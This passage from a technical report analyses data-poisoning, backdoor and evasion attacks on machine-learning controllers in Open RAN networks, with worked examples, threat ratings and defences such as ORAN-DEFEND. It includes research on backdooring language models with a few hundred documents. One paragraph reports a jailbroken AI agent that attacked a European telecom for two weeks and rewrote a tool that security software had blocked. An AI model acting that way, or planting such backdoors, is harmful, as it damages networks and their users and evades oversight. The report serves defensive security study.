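The table lists the entry points from the outside in. Its fourth column shows whether false data reaches a model already in service (live input), the data stored to train the next model (training), or both.

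| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Data within reach | Live input or training | Ordinary control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subscriber's device | A modified phone with a working SIM | That phone's own reports | Both | Comparison with the base station's own measurements |
| Botnet of devices | Malware on many phones or other connected devices | Reports from all of them | Both | Screening for devices that behave oddly |
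| Fake base station | A transmitter near the phones | Honest phones' readings of nearby cells | Both | Comparison with the operator's list of real cells |
| Compromised base station, or a partner's in a shared network | Control of its software, or valid credentials | Reports from every phone it serves, plus its own counters and alarms | Both | Patching, short-lived credentials, separation between operators |
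| E2 interface | A position on the link | Measurements on their way to the near-real-time controller | Live; training if the operator stores them | Encryption and authentication |
| xApp or rApp | The operator's approval, or a flaw in an approved application | Any shared data it has permission to write | Mostly live for xApps; both for rApps | Narrow write permissions, vetting before installation |
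| Insider or contractor | A login to the data store | Stored records and labels | Training | Limited permissions, a second person's approval, change logs |
| Supplier of labels, datasets or pretrained models | A contract, or a public download that the operator uses | Whatever it supplies | Training; live if it supplies a continuing feed | Checks on origin, testing before use |

Encryption can stop tampering on the E2 interface, but some of these controls only make an attack harder. Screening for a botnet, for example, works only if the infected devices look different from healthy ones.

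### Phones and fake base stations

*Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (2022), by Habler, Bitton and colleagues from Ben-Gurion University and Deutsche Telekom, is an early systematic account of these routes. It describes six possible attackers, what each could know about a model, and which data each could touch. The six are the developers of control applications, the developers of the controller's own software, the providers of container software (which keeps applications separate on a shared machine), the hardware providers, users' devices, and outside suppliers of data or models.

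A phone has one of the weakest positions in this scheme. It can falsify its own readings, and it learns about the model only from the decisions that affect it, such as a move to another cell. Habler and colleagues also say that poisoning requires write access to the training set, which their scheme doesn't give to phones.

That condition is too strict for an operator that trains on stored phone reports, because the operator itself copies the false reading into the training set. The O-RAN Alliance's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), an industry catalogue of possible attacks, allows for this by including an attacker who controls one data source and poisons a model without knowing its algorithm or settings. Habler and colleagues had more precise attacks in mind, in which the attacker calculates which few training records to change to cause errors on chosen cases. A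 phone owner who sends false readings blindly can't target errors this way.

A single phone also has little effect on the training data. Suppose a model learns from the average signal strength of 200 phones in a cell. One phone that overstates its signal by 20 decibels raises the average by 0.1 decibels, while 40 such phones raise it by 4. Mayhoub and colleagues therefore describe botnets, groups of hijacked devices under one attacker's control, as a way to poison data on a larger scale. To affect a particular cell, though, enough of the devices have to be in it. A thousand infected phones spread over a country would barely change the data from any one cell, but a few dozen infected meters in one apartment block might change it noticeably.

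A phone can't directly falsify measurements that the base station makes itself, such as throughput. It can change them only by behaving differently, perhaps by downloading data it doesn't need. The base station then counts real traffic, but a forecasting model trained on those counts will predict more demand than customers actually have.

A fake base station can corrupt data without connecting to the operator's network. Phones measure the signals they receive from nearby cells, so a transmitter that imitates a real cell can make uncompromised phones report a strong neighbouring cell where there is none. Ideally, each station would digitally sign its broadcasts so that phones could check them. According to the threat model, 3GPP has studied this but has not reached agreement.

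*O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), an edition of an older version of the catalogue published by the European standards body ETSI, rates a standalone fake station as a high risk to privacy because it can track subscribers and intercept their identities. The rating is therefore little evidence of how likely anyone is to use such a station to corrupt measurements.

### Base stations and the E2 link

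A compromised base station is far more useful to an attacker than a compromised phone. The base station passes on reports from every phone it serves and adds its own counters, so an attacker who controls it can make the reports and counters agree. Comparing them then doesn't reveal the false data.

An attacker may be able to connect a rogue station instead of breaking into an existing one. Rogue femtocells passed as KT's own for months, although the known harm did not include false measurements.

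An operator that shares a network with others may also be able to insert false data. When several operators use one radio unit, one acts as host and the others as tenants. ETSI lists attacks in which a tenant exploits weak authentication to get through the shared unit into the host's equipment or another tenant's. If the partners also train a model on pooled measurements, a dishonest partner can overstate its own demand in its normal reports without breaking into anything. A model that divides capacity between the partners may then learn to favour it.

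An attacker on the E2 interface sits between uncompromised equipment and an uncompromised controller. Mayhoub and colleagues describe attackers who inject false KPIs there by impersonating a legitimate sender. The standard remedy is IPsec, which encrypts and authenticates network traffic. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) cites an overhead of 57 bytes per packet, plus encryption time. That makes a 100-byte packet 57% larger but a 1,000-byte packet less than 6% larger. The delay is a more serious concern because an xApp may have only milliseconds to act.

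### Applications with too much access

xApps on the same controller exchange information through a common database, the shared data layer. An xApp that predicts congestion, for instance, may need to write its predictions there for others to use. The danger comes when its permission also covers the measurements that other xApps read.

*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) bases its threat model partly on the mistake of setting access rules too loosely. A malicious xApp with legitimate permission to write to part of the database inserts false measurements that another application's model then reads. The xApp needs no direct access to that model. The paper calls this a form of data poisoning, but under the definitions used earlier it is evasion, unless the operator also trains on the altered records.

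rApps have a wider reach because they work with network-wide history and can take part in training. Riggio (2026), in *Mapping the rApp Attack Surface*, examines them in detail and finds four main threats: a corrupted supply chain, manipulated policies, stolen data, and movement from one compromised rApp into others.

Riggio distinguishes five sources of these threats. A vendor may be malicious, or an honest vendor's software build system may be compromised. An honest rApp may have more access than it needs. Attackers may also break in through the environment in which the rApps run, or through the platform's administrative controls. These sources call for different remedies. For example, monitoring can't reliably pick out an honest rApp with excessive access, because everything it does is authorised, so the operator has to narrow its permissions before it starts work.

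In Riggio's account, an attacker poisons the non-real-time controller through its feedback. The controller observes how the network performs under its current policies and adjusts them. A malicious rApp that misreports the results or biases the training data can lead the controller to choose steadily worse policies, though no single policy looks wrong. Riggio argues that the damage could outlast the attack because the controller's model would have settled on a poor way of running the network. The argument is plausible, but Riggio supports it with an illustrative scenario rather than a measurement.

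### Insiders and suppliers

Someone with a login to the data store can change records that are already stored, which a phone or base station cannot do. A compromised base station can falsify only what it reports while the attacker controls it, but an employee or contractor might edit two years of records in an afternoon. The threat model separately lists an insider who uses authorised access to poison training data or models in the management platform. It also lists people who alter or delete logs to hide what they did, so a change log is a weak control if the person who changes the data can also edit the log.

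People who label training data can also poison it. A traffic-forecasting model takes its labels from the network, but a model that recognises faults or fraud may need people to label its examples. A contractor could mark certain faults as harmless while leaving every measurement accurate, so checks on the measurements would not detect the false labels.

Suppliers may have even more control. Habler and colleagues assume that an outside provider of data or models, including labellers and verifiers, fully controls the training set, the training process and the model. Their summary table, however, lists the same provider as having only a phone's level of access. The assumption of full control fits better where an operator buys a finished model.

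*Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) also treats externally trained models as a new way for attackers to get into Open RAN, and warns about the interfaces used to update them. If those interfaces lack proper access control, an outsider can send a malicious update to a model that was sound when the operator bought it.

Any of this can happen even when the supplier is honest. In the SolarWinds attack, which Habler and colleagues cite, intruders reached a software company's customers by tampering with its product. Poisoning can also pass from one model to another. An operator may save money by taking a public model and training it further on the operator's own data, but according to the threat model, malicious examples in the original training data can still affect the result. Cleaning the operator's own data doesn't prevent this.

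### How the O-RAN Alliance rates the threats

The threat model scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 3 and multiplies them:

risk = severity × likelihood

A result of 6 or 9 is high, 3 or 4 is medium, and 1 or 2 is low. The version completed in December 2024 lists 37 threats to machine learning, including theft of data and models. It rates 17 as high and 20 as medium. These are the main ones that involve false data:

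| Threat | Code | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning without knowledge of the algorithm | T-AIML-DP-01 | Medium | High |
| Poisoning with partial knowledge | T-AIML-DP-02 | Medium | High |
| Poisoning with full knowledge | T-AIML-DP-03 | Medium | High |
| Control of part of the training data | T-AIML-IM-1 | Low | Medium |
| Deliberately wrong labels | T-AIML-IM-3 | Low | Medium |
| Poisoning through the supply chain | T-AIML-SC-01 | Medium | High |
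| Backdoor through the supply chain | T-AIML-SC-03 | Low | Medium |
| Manipulated feedback to a model in service | T-AIML-MS-02 | Medium | High |
| Evasion | T-AIML-EV-01 | Medium | High |

All 37 threats have the maximum severity and none has a high likelihood, so each score depends only on whether the likelihood was judged low (a score of 3) or medium (a score of 6). The usual reason given for a medium rating is that the attack "needs sophistication", and for a low rating that it "needs high sophistication".

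The catalogue's scores do not follow that judgement very consistently. Controlling part of the training data (IM-1) is nearly the same attack as injecting poisoned data from a compromised source (DP-01), but one is rated a medium risk and the other high. Poisoning with full knowledge of the algorithm gets the same likelihood as poisoning with none, although far fewer people could do the former. The catalogue is useful as a checklist, but I would not use its scores to decide which threat to deal with first.

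The severity scores are open to question too. On the scale in ETSI's edition, high severity for integrity means a complete change in how the system normally functions. A poisoned model that shuts down busy cells would meet that definition. One that makes handovers slightly worse would probably count as medium severity, which combined with a medium likelihood would give a score of 4, a medium risk.

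ETSI's edition has only three entries for machine learning, covering poisoned training data, altered models, and public models with hidden malicious behaviour. None has a risk score. Although the edition came out in June 2025, an operator that consults it will miss most of the later work.

Riggio criticises the O-RAN Alliance for looking for attacks at the interfaces between components, which overlooks a trusted application that does harm through authorised channels. Riggio also argues that official documents underrate the risk from rApps. Both criticisms are slightly overstated. The December 2024 version of the Alliance's analysis lists manipulated feedback and links it to malicious rApps, and ETSI's edition had already rated all seven of its rApp threats as high. The medium rating that Riggio disputes comes from a different document, the Quad Open RAN Security Report.

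Riggio's claim about the lack of safeguards is better supported. The O-RAN Alliance acknowledges in its threat model that it had specified protection for data travelling over its interfaces, but not yet for training datasets or trained models.

### Why encryption and authentication are not enough

A message can contain false data even if it is encrypted, authenticated and passes an integrity check. Encryption hides the message from outsiders, authentication shows who sent it, and an integrity check shows that nobody changed it on the way.

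In the earlier example, a phone receives 20 Mbps while the controller reads 14. If someone changed the figure on the E2 interface, the integrity check would fail and the controller could reject the report. But if an attacker controls the base station's software and writes 14 before the station protects the message, the report arrives intact from a genuine base station and passes every check. A phone with a valid SIM, an xApp with permission to write, or an employee with a password can also introduce false data that passes the checks.

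Checking the format of a message doesn't solve this either. In Riggio's example, the open-source version of the non-real-time controller confirms that a policy has the required fields and that the values are within set limits. A policy that cuts a customer's guaranteed download speed by 25% can pass, because the software doesn't compare it with earlier policies or with actual network conditions. A policy is a command, but a false measurement can get through in the same way if its value is within the normal range.

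These protections are still worth having because they block outsiders on the link and equipment without valid credentials. An attacker must therefore control a trusted source. To detect a false value from such a source, the operator needs other evidence about the same event, preferably from equipment the attacker doesn't control.

### Has anyone poisoned an operator's control model?

The sources above contain no confirmed case of anyone poisoning a telecom operator's training data, but this does not show that it has never happened. The threat analyses reason from the design of the network and use constructed scenarios or laboratory tests. Habler and colleagues attacked a traffic-steering model, but they did so in the O-RAN reference software and used evasion rather than poisoning. None of the operator breaches described earlier is known to have involved altered training data.

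There is much better evidence that attackers can get inside. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an intrusion that the security company Malbear Labs discovered through files the attacker had left unprotected. An AI agent, given instructions designed to override its safety training, spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecom provider and 13 organisations hosted on its infrastructure. The agent got in through a flaw in Cisco's BroadWorks software, which Cisco fixed in August 2026. The human in charge sent only brief messages, such as "Go on". When security software blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent wrote a replacement.

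The agent reported reaching subscribers' billing records and about 80 backups from a system that monitors the provider's business customers. Mascellino notes that Malbear didn't say whether it had checked these claims with the victims. The case shows that an intruder can spend weeks inside an operator's systems with little human effort. However, the account describes data being accessed and extracted, with no mention of altered records. Reading a backup also doesn't let an attacker change the data that a model will learn from.

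One explanation for the lack of confirmed poisoning is that poisoning is rare. Attractive targets are still few, as the earlier survey figures suggest, and the rewards are uncertain. A spy can use stolen call records immediately, while a poisoned model might make a network slightly worse after its next retraining. Someone with network access who wants to cause an outage can probably find a faster way.

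The other explanation is that poisoning is hard to notice. In Riggio's scenario, a malicious rApp gradually takes capacity away from business customers. The operator's engineers blame seasonal growth in demand, start planning for more capacity, and never open a security investigation. According to the threat model, an attacker who knows the algorithm can poison it slowly enough to make detection very difficult. Inconsistent records from different vendors make detection even harder.

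Rarity seems the better explanation for now, mainly because so few operators have given models this kind of control. The other explanation would fit the lack of reported attacks whether there had been none or fifty. But the lack of reports is stronger evidence against some attacks than others. If a poisoned model had switched off busy cells, customers would have complained within hours and engineers would have looked for the cause. If a model gave one group of customers 3% less capacity, engineers might never investigate.

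## How does poisoned training data change a control model?

Training software fits a model's settings to the records it receives, whether or not those records are true. An attacker who controls some of the records can therefore influence the settings. How much depends on which records they alter, what they want the model to do, and how often the operator retrains it.

### One optimisation problem inside another

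Write *D* for the training data and θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The operator's software computes

θ(*D*) = the θ with the smallest total error on *D*

The attacker replaces *D* with an altered version, *D*′, and chooses the alterations to

maximise *H*(θ(*D*′)), where *D*′ differs from *D* in at most *k* records

*H* measures what the attacker wants, for example how often the model switches off equipment in a busy cell. The operator's problem is nested inside the attacker's, because the false records affect the network only through the model trained on them. To find out exactly what one set of changes would achieve, the attacker has to train the model with those changes.

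That takes a lot of computing power and inside knowledge. Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025), in *How to Poison an xApp*, note that solving both levels requires complete access to the model and the dataset. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, an early study of specially crafted training points, also assumes that the attacker knows the training data. The paper describes this assumption as generally unrealistic, but notes that an attacker could use substitute data from the same source. An operator's leaked KPIs would work well as substitute data, so a data leak can make later poisoning more precise.

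### How one record moves a forecast

Suppose a cell has two carriers, which are separate frequency channels of equal capacity. A model uses the number of connected phones to forecast the cell's load as a percentage of the carriers' combined capacity. When the forecast is 40% or less, the operator switches one carrier off to save power. At a true load of 40%, the remaining carrier is 80% full.

The model is a straight line fitted by least squares to five records. On accurate data it learns that load = 10 + 0.5 × phones. The last two columns show its forecasts after an attacker lowers one recorded load by 40 points.

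| Phones | True load | Forecast from accurate data | Forecast if the 100-phone record reads 20% | Forecast if the 60-phone record reads 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 20% | 28% | 12% |
| 40 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 22% |
| 60 | 40% | 40% | 32% | 32% |
| 80 | 50% | 50% | 34% | 42% |
| 100 | 60% | 60% | 36% | 52% |

Falsifying the 100-phone record brings every forecast below 40%, so the second carrier stays off all day. At the busiest time, demand on the remaining carrier reaches 120% of its capacity. Falsifying the 60-phone record by the same amount lowers every forecast by 8 points but doesn't change any decisions.

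The difference comes from the position of the record. If an attacker changes the load in record *i* by Δ, the forecast for *x* phones changes by

Δ × [1/*n* + (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*x* − *x̄*)/*S*]

Here *n* is the number of records, *x̄* is the average number of phones and *S* is the sum of the squared distances from that average, which is 4,000 in this example. For the 100-phone record and a forecast at 100 phones, the change is −40 × (1/5 + 1,600/4,000), or −24 points. Changing a record at the average only shifts the line up or down, but changing one far from the average also tilts it. An attacker who can alter only a few records would therefore choose ones from hours when the number of phones is far from the average.

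The effect of this kind of attack depends on the share of records that are false, so each false record has less effect when the operator has more data. If the operator has 20 records for each of the five phone counts, one false record lowers the busiest forecast by only 1.2 points, and the attacker must falsify 20 to lower it by the full 24.

### Degradation, targeted errors and backdoors

An attacker who only wants to make a model worse can alter records without much planning, but this does little damage for the amount of false data it requires. In *Exploring Multiclass Data Poisoning within an Industrial 5G Private Network*, Paracha, Baiyekusi and colleagues (2025) found that 20% poisoned data reduced the performance of three common types of model by about 6–7%, and that of a neural network by only 2%. The operator can also detect the degradation by testing the model on good data.

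The carrier attack causes a targeted error. The forecast for 40 phones remains exactly right, and the one for 20 phones is wrong but harmless. The model fails in the busy hours, when the failure hurts customers. An operator that checks only the average error across the day might accept the model, especially if quiet hours make up most of the test data.

A backdoor needs an input that the attacker can switch on later. Suppose the load model also takes a maintenance flag as input, and the flag is 0 in every genuine record. The attacker adds one record with 100 phones, a load of 10% and the flag set to 1. Least squares can fit this record perfectly by giving the flag a weight of −50. Forecasts then stay the same as before the attack until the flag is set to 1, which lowers every forecast by 50 percentage points and causes the carrier to switch off.

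The result would be the same whether the operator had five genuine records or five million, because none of them has the flag set and so none contradicts the false one. Real training methods usually discourage a model from relying so heavily on a single record, so an attacker would need more than one false record. But the example shows why a backdoor can take far less poisoned data than a general change in behaviour.

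Experiments on intrusion detectors, which classify network traffic as normal or malicious, had similar results. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) used a public dataset that describes each traffic flow with more than 80 features. Altering 0.001% of the training data, or one record in 100,000, was enough to plant an effective backdoor without reducing performance on clean data.

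### Slow poisoning

Traffic patterns change, so operators retrain their models on recent data. Retraining eventually removes the effect of old poisoned data, but it also lets an attacker shift the model in small steps, each of which looks normal compared with the one before.

Suppose an operator retrains weekly and rejects any load reading more than 10 points from last week's average. The true load is always 40%. If an attacker reports 80% straight away, the filter rejects the readings. If the attacker controls one fifth of the readings and always reports 10 points above last week's average, the average rises to 42% in the first week and then levels off at 42.5%, because the genuine readings keep pulling it back towards 40%.

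If the attacker controls three fifths of the readings, the average rises to 46%, then 49.6%, then 51.8%. The true reading of 40% is now more than 10 points away, so the filter starts to reject the genuine readings and keep the false ones. From then on the average rises by 10 points a week. An attacker who has taken over a base station may control all the readings from its cells, and could then raise the average that fast from the start.

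The early network experiments on slow poisoning tested a detector of unusual traffic in internet backbones, the high-capacity links between major sites. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) used data from Abilene, a backbone with 12 sites. The data included a measurement every five minutes, or 2,016 a week, for each of 54 links.

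The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns along which data vary most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so four patterns described most of the normal variation. The detector raised an alarm when traffic deviated too far from these patterns.

The simulated attacker wanted to send a flood of traffic along one route without setting off the alarm. In the week before the flood, they added junk traffic to that route, mostly when it was already busy. This made the route's traffic more variable, so the patterns PCA learned shifted towards that route, and large swings on it counted as normal. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. With an average of 4% extra traffic on the route's links, it missed twice as many, and with 10% extra, it missed 24%.

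The slow version of the attack, called "Boiling Frog", raised the volume by 5% a week. After three weeks, a flood had a 50% chance of getting past the detector. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) assumed that the operator removed every anomaly the detector found before retraining it. The attack still worked because the attacker had been influencing the training of that same detector.

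The 2009 paper also writes the attack as the nested problem above, in which the attacker chooses which junk traffic to add, within a limit, so that the retrained detector lets through the largest possible flood. To solve it, the attacker would have to know the traffic on every link, including future traffic, which the researchers call unrealistic. Their figures for the more modest attack are more useful to an operator, because that attacker needed to know only the traffic on the link where they added the junk.

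The attacker in these experiments sent real junk traffic across the network and falsified no measurements. The researchers assumed that routers reported the traffic correctly, so authenticating the reports would have made no difference. The detector is old and does a different job from an xApp, so the percentages don't carry over, but any model that retrains on recent traffic is exposed to the same kind of attack.

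### When decisions become training data

A control model affects the network that produces its next training set. In the carrier example, the poisoned model leaves only one carrier on when 100 phones are connected. That carrier has only 50% of the cell's usual capacity, so the operator accurately records a load of 50%, although customer demand was 60%.

If the operator now retrains on five accurate new records, the forecast for 100 phones is 54%. This is still too low, but it is above 40%, so the carrier comes back on and later records show the full demand. Here the loop slows the recovery slightly and then corrects itself.

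Other models don't get that chance to correct the error. Suppose poisoned records teach a traffic-steering model that calls drop whenever it moves phones to a particular cell. The model stops moving phones there, so the operator collects no new records that would contradict the poisoned ones. Even if the poisoned records eventually drop out of the training data, the model might still avoid the cell unless the operator makes it try the cell from time to time.

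Habler and colleagues describe a more direct loop in traffic steering, in which the operator stores the manipulated signals with the wrong classifications they caused, then retrains on both. Filters don't fully solve the problem if they let a little poisoned data through each time. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* found that small errors in the defences accumulate, so continuously trained models eventually acquire backdoors.

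Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, warn that a poisoned model may stay in service for a long time without raising suspicion and distort the plans that managers base on it. For instance, if the model's forecasts for a district are too low, the operator may not build enough capacity there. Adding that capacity later would take much longer than retraining the model.

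### A poisoned xApp in a working network

Few experiments trace the effects of poisoned data through to a user's connection. Luo Chen, Segura and colleagues at the University of Málaga did so for an O-RAN scenario in *Alteración de datos E2E* (2024). They tested both poisoning and evasion, and studied the direct effects on how users perceived the service.

The later work by Losada and colleagues, several of whom are also at Málaga, measures the downsides of defending a model. They poison between 5% and 40% of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs of things such as animals and vehicles. Using a standard collection makes the results easy to compare with other research on poisoning, but we can't tell from them what the same share of poisoned data would do to a network cell.

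Lacava and colleagues trained an xApp that divides a base station's 50 resource blocks among three slices, choosing from 21 possible allocations. They used reinforcement learning on 73 hours of KPIs from seven base stations and 42 user devices in Colosseum, a large network emulator with real radios.

The attacker in this experiment is the supplier that trains the xApp. It wants to starve the slice for ordinary mobile broadband, perhaps because a competitor's customers use that slice. The supplier trains the xApp to give the slice three blocks, the minimum, whenever the trigger appears. After installation, someone activates the backdoor by tampering with the measurements on the E2 interface.

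The researchers tried two triggers. One used plausible values: 19 connected phones and a reading of 15 for power headroom, which is how much more power a phone could transmit with. The other used impossible values, such as a throughput of −2 Mbps. Both worked about equally well. The plausible values were within the normal range, but the original data had no record with 19 phones and only had headroom readings of 0 or 31, so, as with the maintenance flag, no genuine record contradicted the false ones.

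Success depended heavily on the method and the amount of poison. With an attack called SleeperNets, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen allocation about 3% of the time when 0.5% of observations were poisoned, and about 90% of the time at 1% or 10%. At 25%, the success rate fell to about 1%. Lacava and colleagues suggest that the model may have treated so much inconsistent data as irrelevant, or that the poison may have taken over so early that the model always chose the three-block allocation. The attack then stops working as a backdoor, and an operator would reject the model because it performs badly even without the trigger.

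A poisoned xApp then ran on a live network in Colosseum, with one user device on the broadband slice. The slice received about 30 blocks on average until the attack started, about 21 seconds in. Its allocation then dropped to three blocks, and the user's download speed fell by 87% on average. The allocation occasionally jumped back up because about one trigger in ten failed.

This is good evidence that a backdoor can survive installation on a standards-compliant controller and do real harm there. It is weaker evidence about poisoning an operator's own data store, because the attacker had full control of training. Lacava and colleagues considered an attacker who can alter only the data, but judged that case less likely in O-RAN, where models must train offline before deployment, and left it for later work. The attack also has a second stage, in which the attacker writes false measurements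 to the E2 interface. Someone who can do that could mislead an unpoisoned xApp too, though probably with less control over the result.

### Backdoors in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning model trains on transitions, each of which records an observation, the model's action, the reward and the next observation. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger to some observations and changes the corresponding rewards.

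*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest attack. In training examples that contain the trigger, the attacker adds a bonus *b* to the harmful action's true reward and subtracts *b* from the normal action's. For example, if the harmful action lowers service quality by 0.3 points and the normal action doesn't affect it, their true rewards are −0.3 and 0. With *b* = 0.5, the poisoned rewards are 0.2 and −0.5, so the model learns to choose the harmful action whenever the trigger appears. The rewards in examples without the trigger are accurate, so the model behaves well when the trigger is absent.

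They tested four attacks that corrupt the transitions in different ways:

- **TrojDRL** changes observations and rewards while the model is collecting them, and uses a fixed bonus.
- **BadRL** also works during collection, but only at the steps where the choice of action matters most, which keeps the number of changes small.
- **SleeperNets** waits until a training episode has finished and then rewrites its rewards.
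- **Q-Incept** inserts invented transitions into the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which the model learns.

ORAN-DEFEND, their defence, leaves the suspect xApp as it is and cleans the measurements before the xApp reads them. Each input is a window of eight KPIs over 20 time steps, or 160 numbers. KPIs are closely related (a better signal usually means a higher bit rate and fewer errors), so normal windows occupy only a small part of the space of possible ones. From trusted measurements, the defence works out the 20 directions in which normal windows vary most, using much the same mathematics as the Abilene detector. It then projects each new window onto those directions:

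cleaned window = *μ* + *UU*ᵀ(window − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average normal window and the columns of *U* are the 20 directions. For example, suppose there are just two KPIs, signal quality and bit rate, scaled so that they are always equal in normal readings. Normal readings then lie on a diagonal line. If a trigger changes the reading (2, 2) to (3, 1), the projection moves it to the nearest point on the line, which is (2, 2), and so removes the trigger completely. But a trigger that changes (2, 2) to (3, 3) keeps the reading on the line, so the projection leaves it unchanged.

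In the main test, on recorded Colosseum data, the attacks reduced the xApp's total reward from just above zero to as low as about −4.7. The researchers report that projection recovered 100% of the lost reward for all four attacks. However, they had confined every trigger to the directions that the projection removes. In the graph-paper example, every trigger would move the reading straight off the line.

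They also report what happened without that restriction, when the triggers altered the KPIs in ways that partly resembled normal variation:

| Attack | Share of the trigger outside the normal directions | Recovery with projection | Recovery with an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0% | 100% |

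An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a window and rebuilds it. This one was trained only on normal windows, so its reconstructions tended to look normal. Its results are much more encouraging, because it can follow curved relationships between KPIs that a projection misses. But the researchers did not design triggers to get past it, and an attacker who knew about it presumably would.

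The test is also easier because the xApp has only two actions, one normal and one harmful, and the harmful one is never right. An xApp that always chose the normal action, regardless of its measurements, would also achieve full recovery. The 100% figure therefore doesn't show that a cleaned window keeps enough detail for a harder decision, such as choosing among 21 allocations. Uddin and colleagues leave testing on a live controller to future work.

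The defence can itself be poisoned. When 10% of the data used to find the normal directions contained triggers, recovery from the unrestricted BadRL attack fell from 99.9% to zero, because the defence treated the trigger as normal. The attack by Rubinstein and colleagues in 2008 exploited the same weakness.

The two xApp studies got very different results with TrojDRL. It succeeded less than 1% of the time for Lacava and colleagues, while the unrestricted version succeeded every time for Uddin and colleagues. The number of actions available to the model may explain much of the difference, since it should be easier to push a model towards one of two actions than one of 21. Lacava and colleagues also argue that a fixed bonus can't adapt to different network states when the model learns from prerecorded data. A success rate measured on one xApp therefore doesn't reliably predict the success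 rate on another.

A trigger can also be a sequence of events spread over tens or hundreds of steps, each harmless by itself. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Plan2Cleanse* that existing filters, which look for changes to a single observation, aren't suited to such triggers. Their method uses a simulator to search for sequences that make the model perform badly. In simulated O-RAN networks with stealthy triggers, it raised the detection rate by more than 61.4 percentage points. An operator would need a simulator good enough to reproduce the failure, but wouldn't need access to the model's internals.

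### How much poison does it take?

Published figures range from a fifth of the training data to less than two millionths of it:

| Work | Model | Amount of poison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paracha and colleagues | Classifiers for a private 5G network | 20% of data | Performance down 2–7% |
| Rubinstein and colleagues | Backbone traffic detector | 10% extra traffic on one route | Missed floods up from 4% to 24% |
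| Lacava and colleagues | Slicing xApp | 1% of observations | Backdoor works about 90% of the time |
| *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* | Intrusion detector | 0.001% of data | Effective backdoor |

The lowest figure comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The aim was a model that writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish.

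One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no extra protection. This may be because, as with the maintenance flag, clean documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them doesn't change what the model learns about it.

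*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, which studies a different attack on language models, reports that the percentage of poisoned examples matters rather than the count. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. That comparison isn't conclusive, since both sets may have contained more poisoned examples than the attack needed. A better test would keep the 2,000 poisoned examples and add more clean ones. There is also no reason to expect every attack to follow the same rule. A change that clean examples contradict, like the tilted load forecast, should depend on the percentage, while a rare trigger should depend more on the count.

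For xApps, nobody has tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned observations or their number. Lacava and colleagues varied the percentage but always used the same dataset, which had 35.5 million observations after cleaning. If 1% means 1% of that whole dataset, their attack needed about 355,000 false observations. With a dataset ten times larger, it might need the same number or ten times as many.

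### Models trained on tickets, logs and standards documents

The 250-document result matters most for the language models that operators use to answer engineers' questions, sort faults or recommend repairs. An operator is more likely to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on the operator's own tickets, logs and manuals, than to train one from scratch. Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They taught the models to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data.

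A contractor who closes ten tickets a day could write 250 in five weeks. Customers and business partners also write tickets, and logs often copy text from outside, such as the name a user gives a device. An outsider could use the same channel to get poisoned text into the training data and later to deliver the trigger. Standards documents are harder to tamper with at the source, but an operator that downloads unofficial copies loses that protection.

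Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure, but it would also be easy to spot in a ticket archive. A backdoor that makes the model recommend the wrong repair whenever a ticket names a certain site would be more useful to an attacker. The poisoned tickets could read like ordinary ones, but the experiments don't show how many the attacker would need. The harm would also depend on who acts on the recommendation. An engineer may notice that it is strange, whereas an AI agent with permission to change settings might carry it out.

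Further training on clean text weakened the backdoors in a related experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German. The effect faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the training data. An operator that keeps updating a language model on clean tickets may therefore weaken a backdoor without knowing it was there, but can't count on removing it.

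## What happens when the live measurements are false?

False live measurements mislead a trained model without changing it. This is evasion, although researchers, including Alimohammadi and colleagues, often call it poisoning. The difference matters to an operator after an attack because retraining on clean data can repair a poisoned model but does nothing against evasion.

### A cell that overstates its service

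When operators share a network, one may pay another to serve its customers. The owner of a cell then has a financial reason to attract phones that would get better service elsewhere. In *Rogue Cell*, Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025) tested whether a cell could do this by falsifying its own KPIs.

They attacked a traffic-steering chain from the O-RAN Software Community, which publishes open-source controller software. Four xApps make up the chain:

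1. A monitoring xApp stores the KPIs that the cells report.
2. An anomaly detector looks for phones with poor service every 10 milliseconds.
3. A predictor forecasts the service quality that each of those phones would get from each neighbouring cell.
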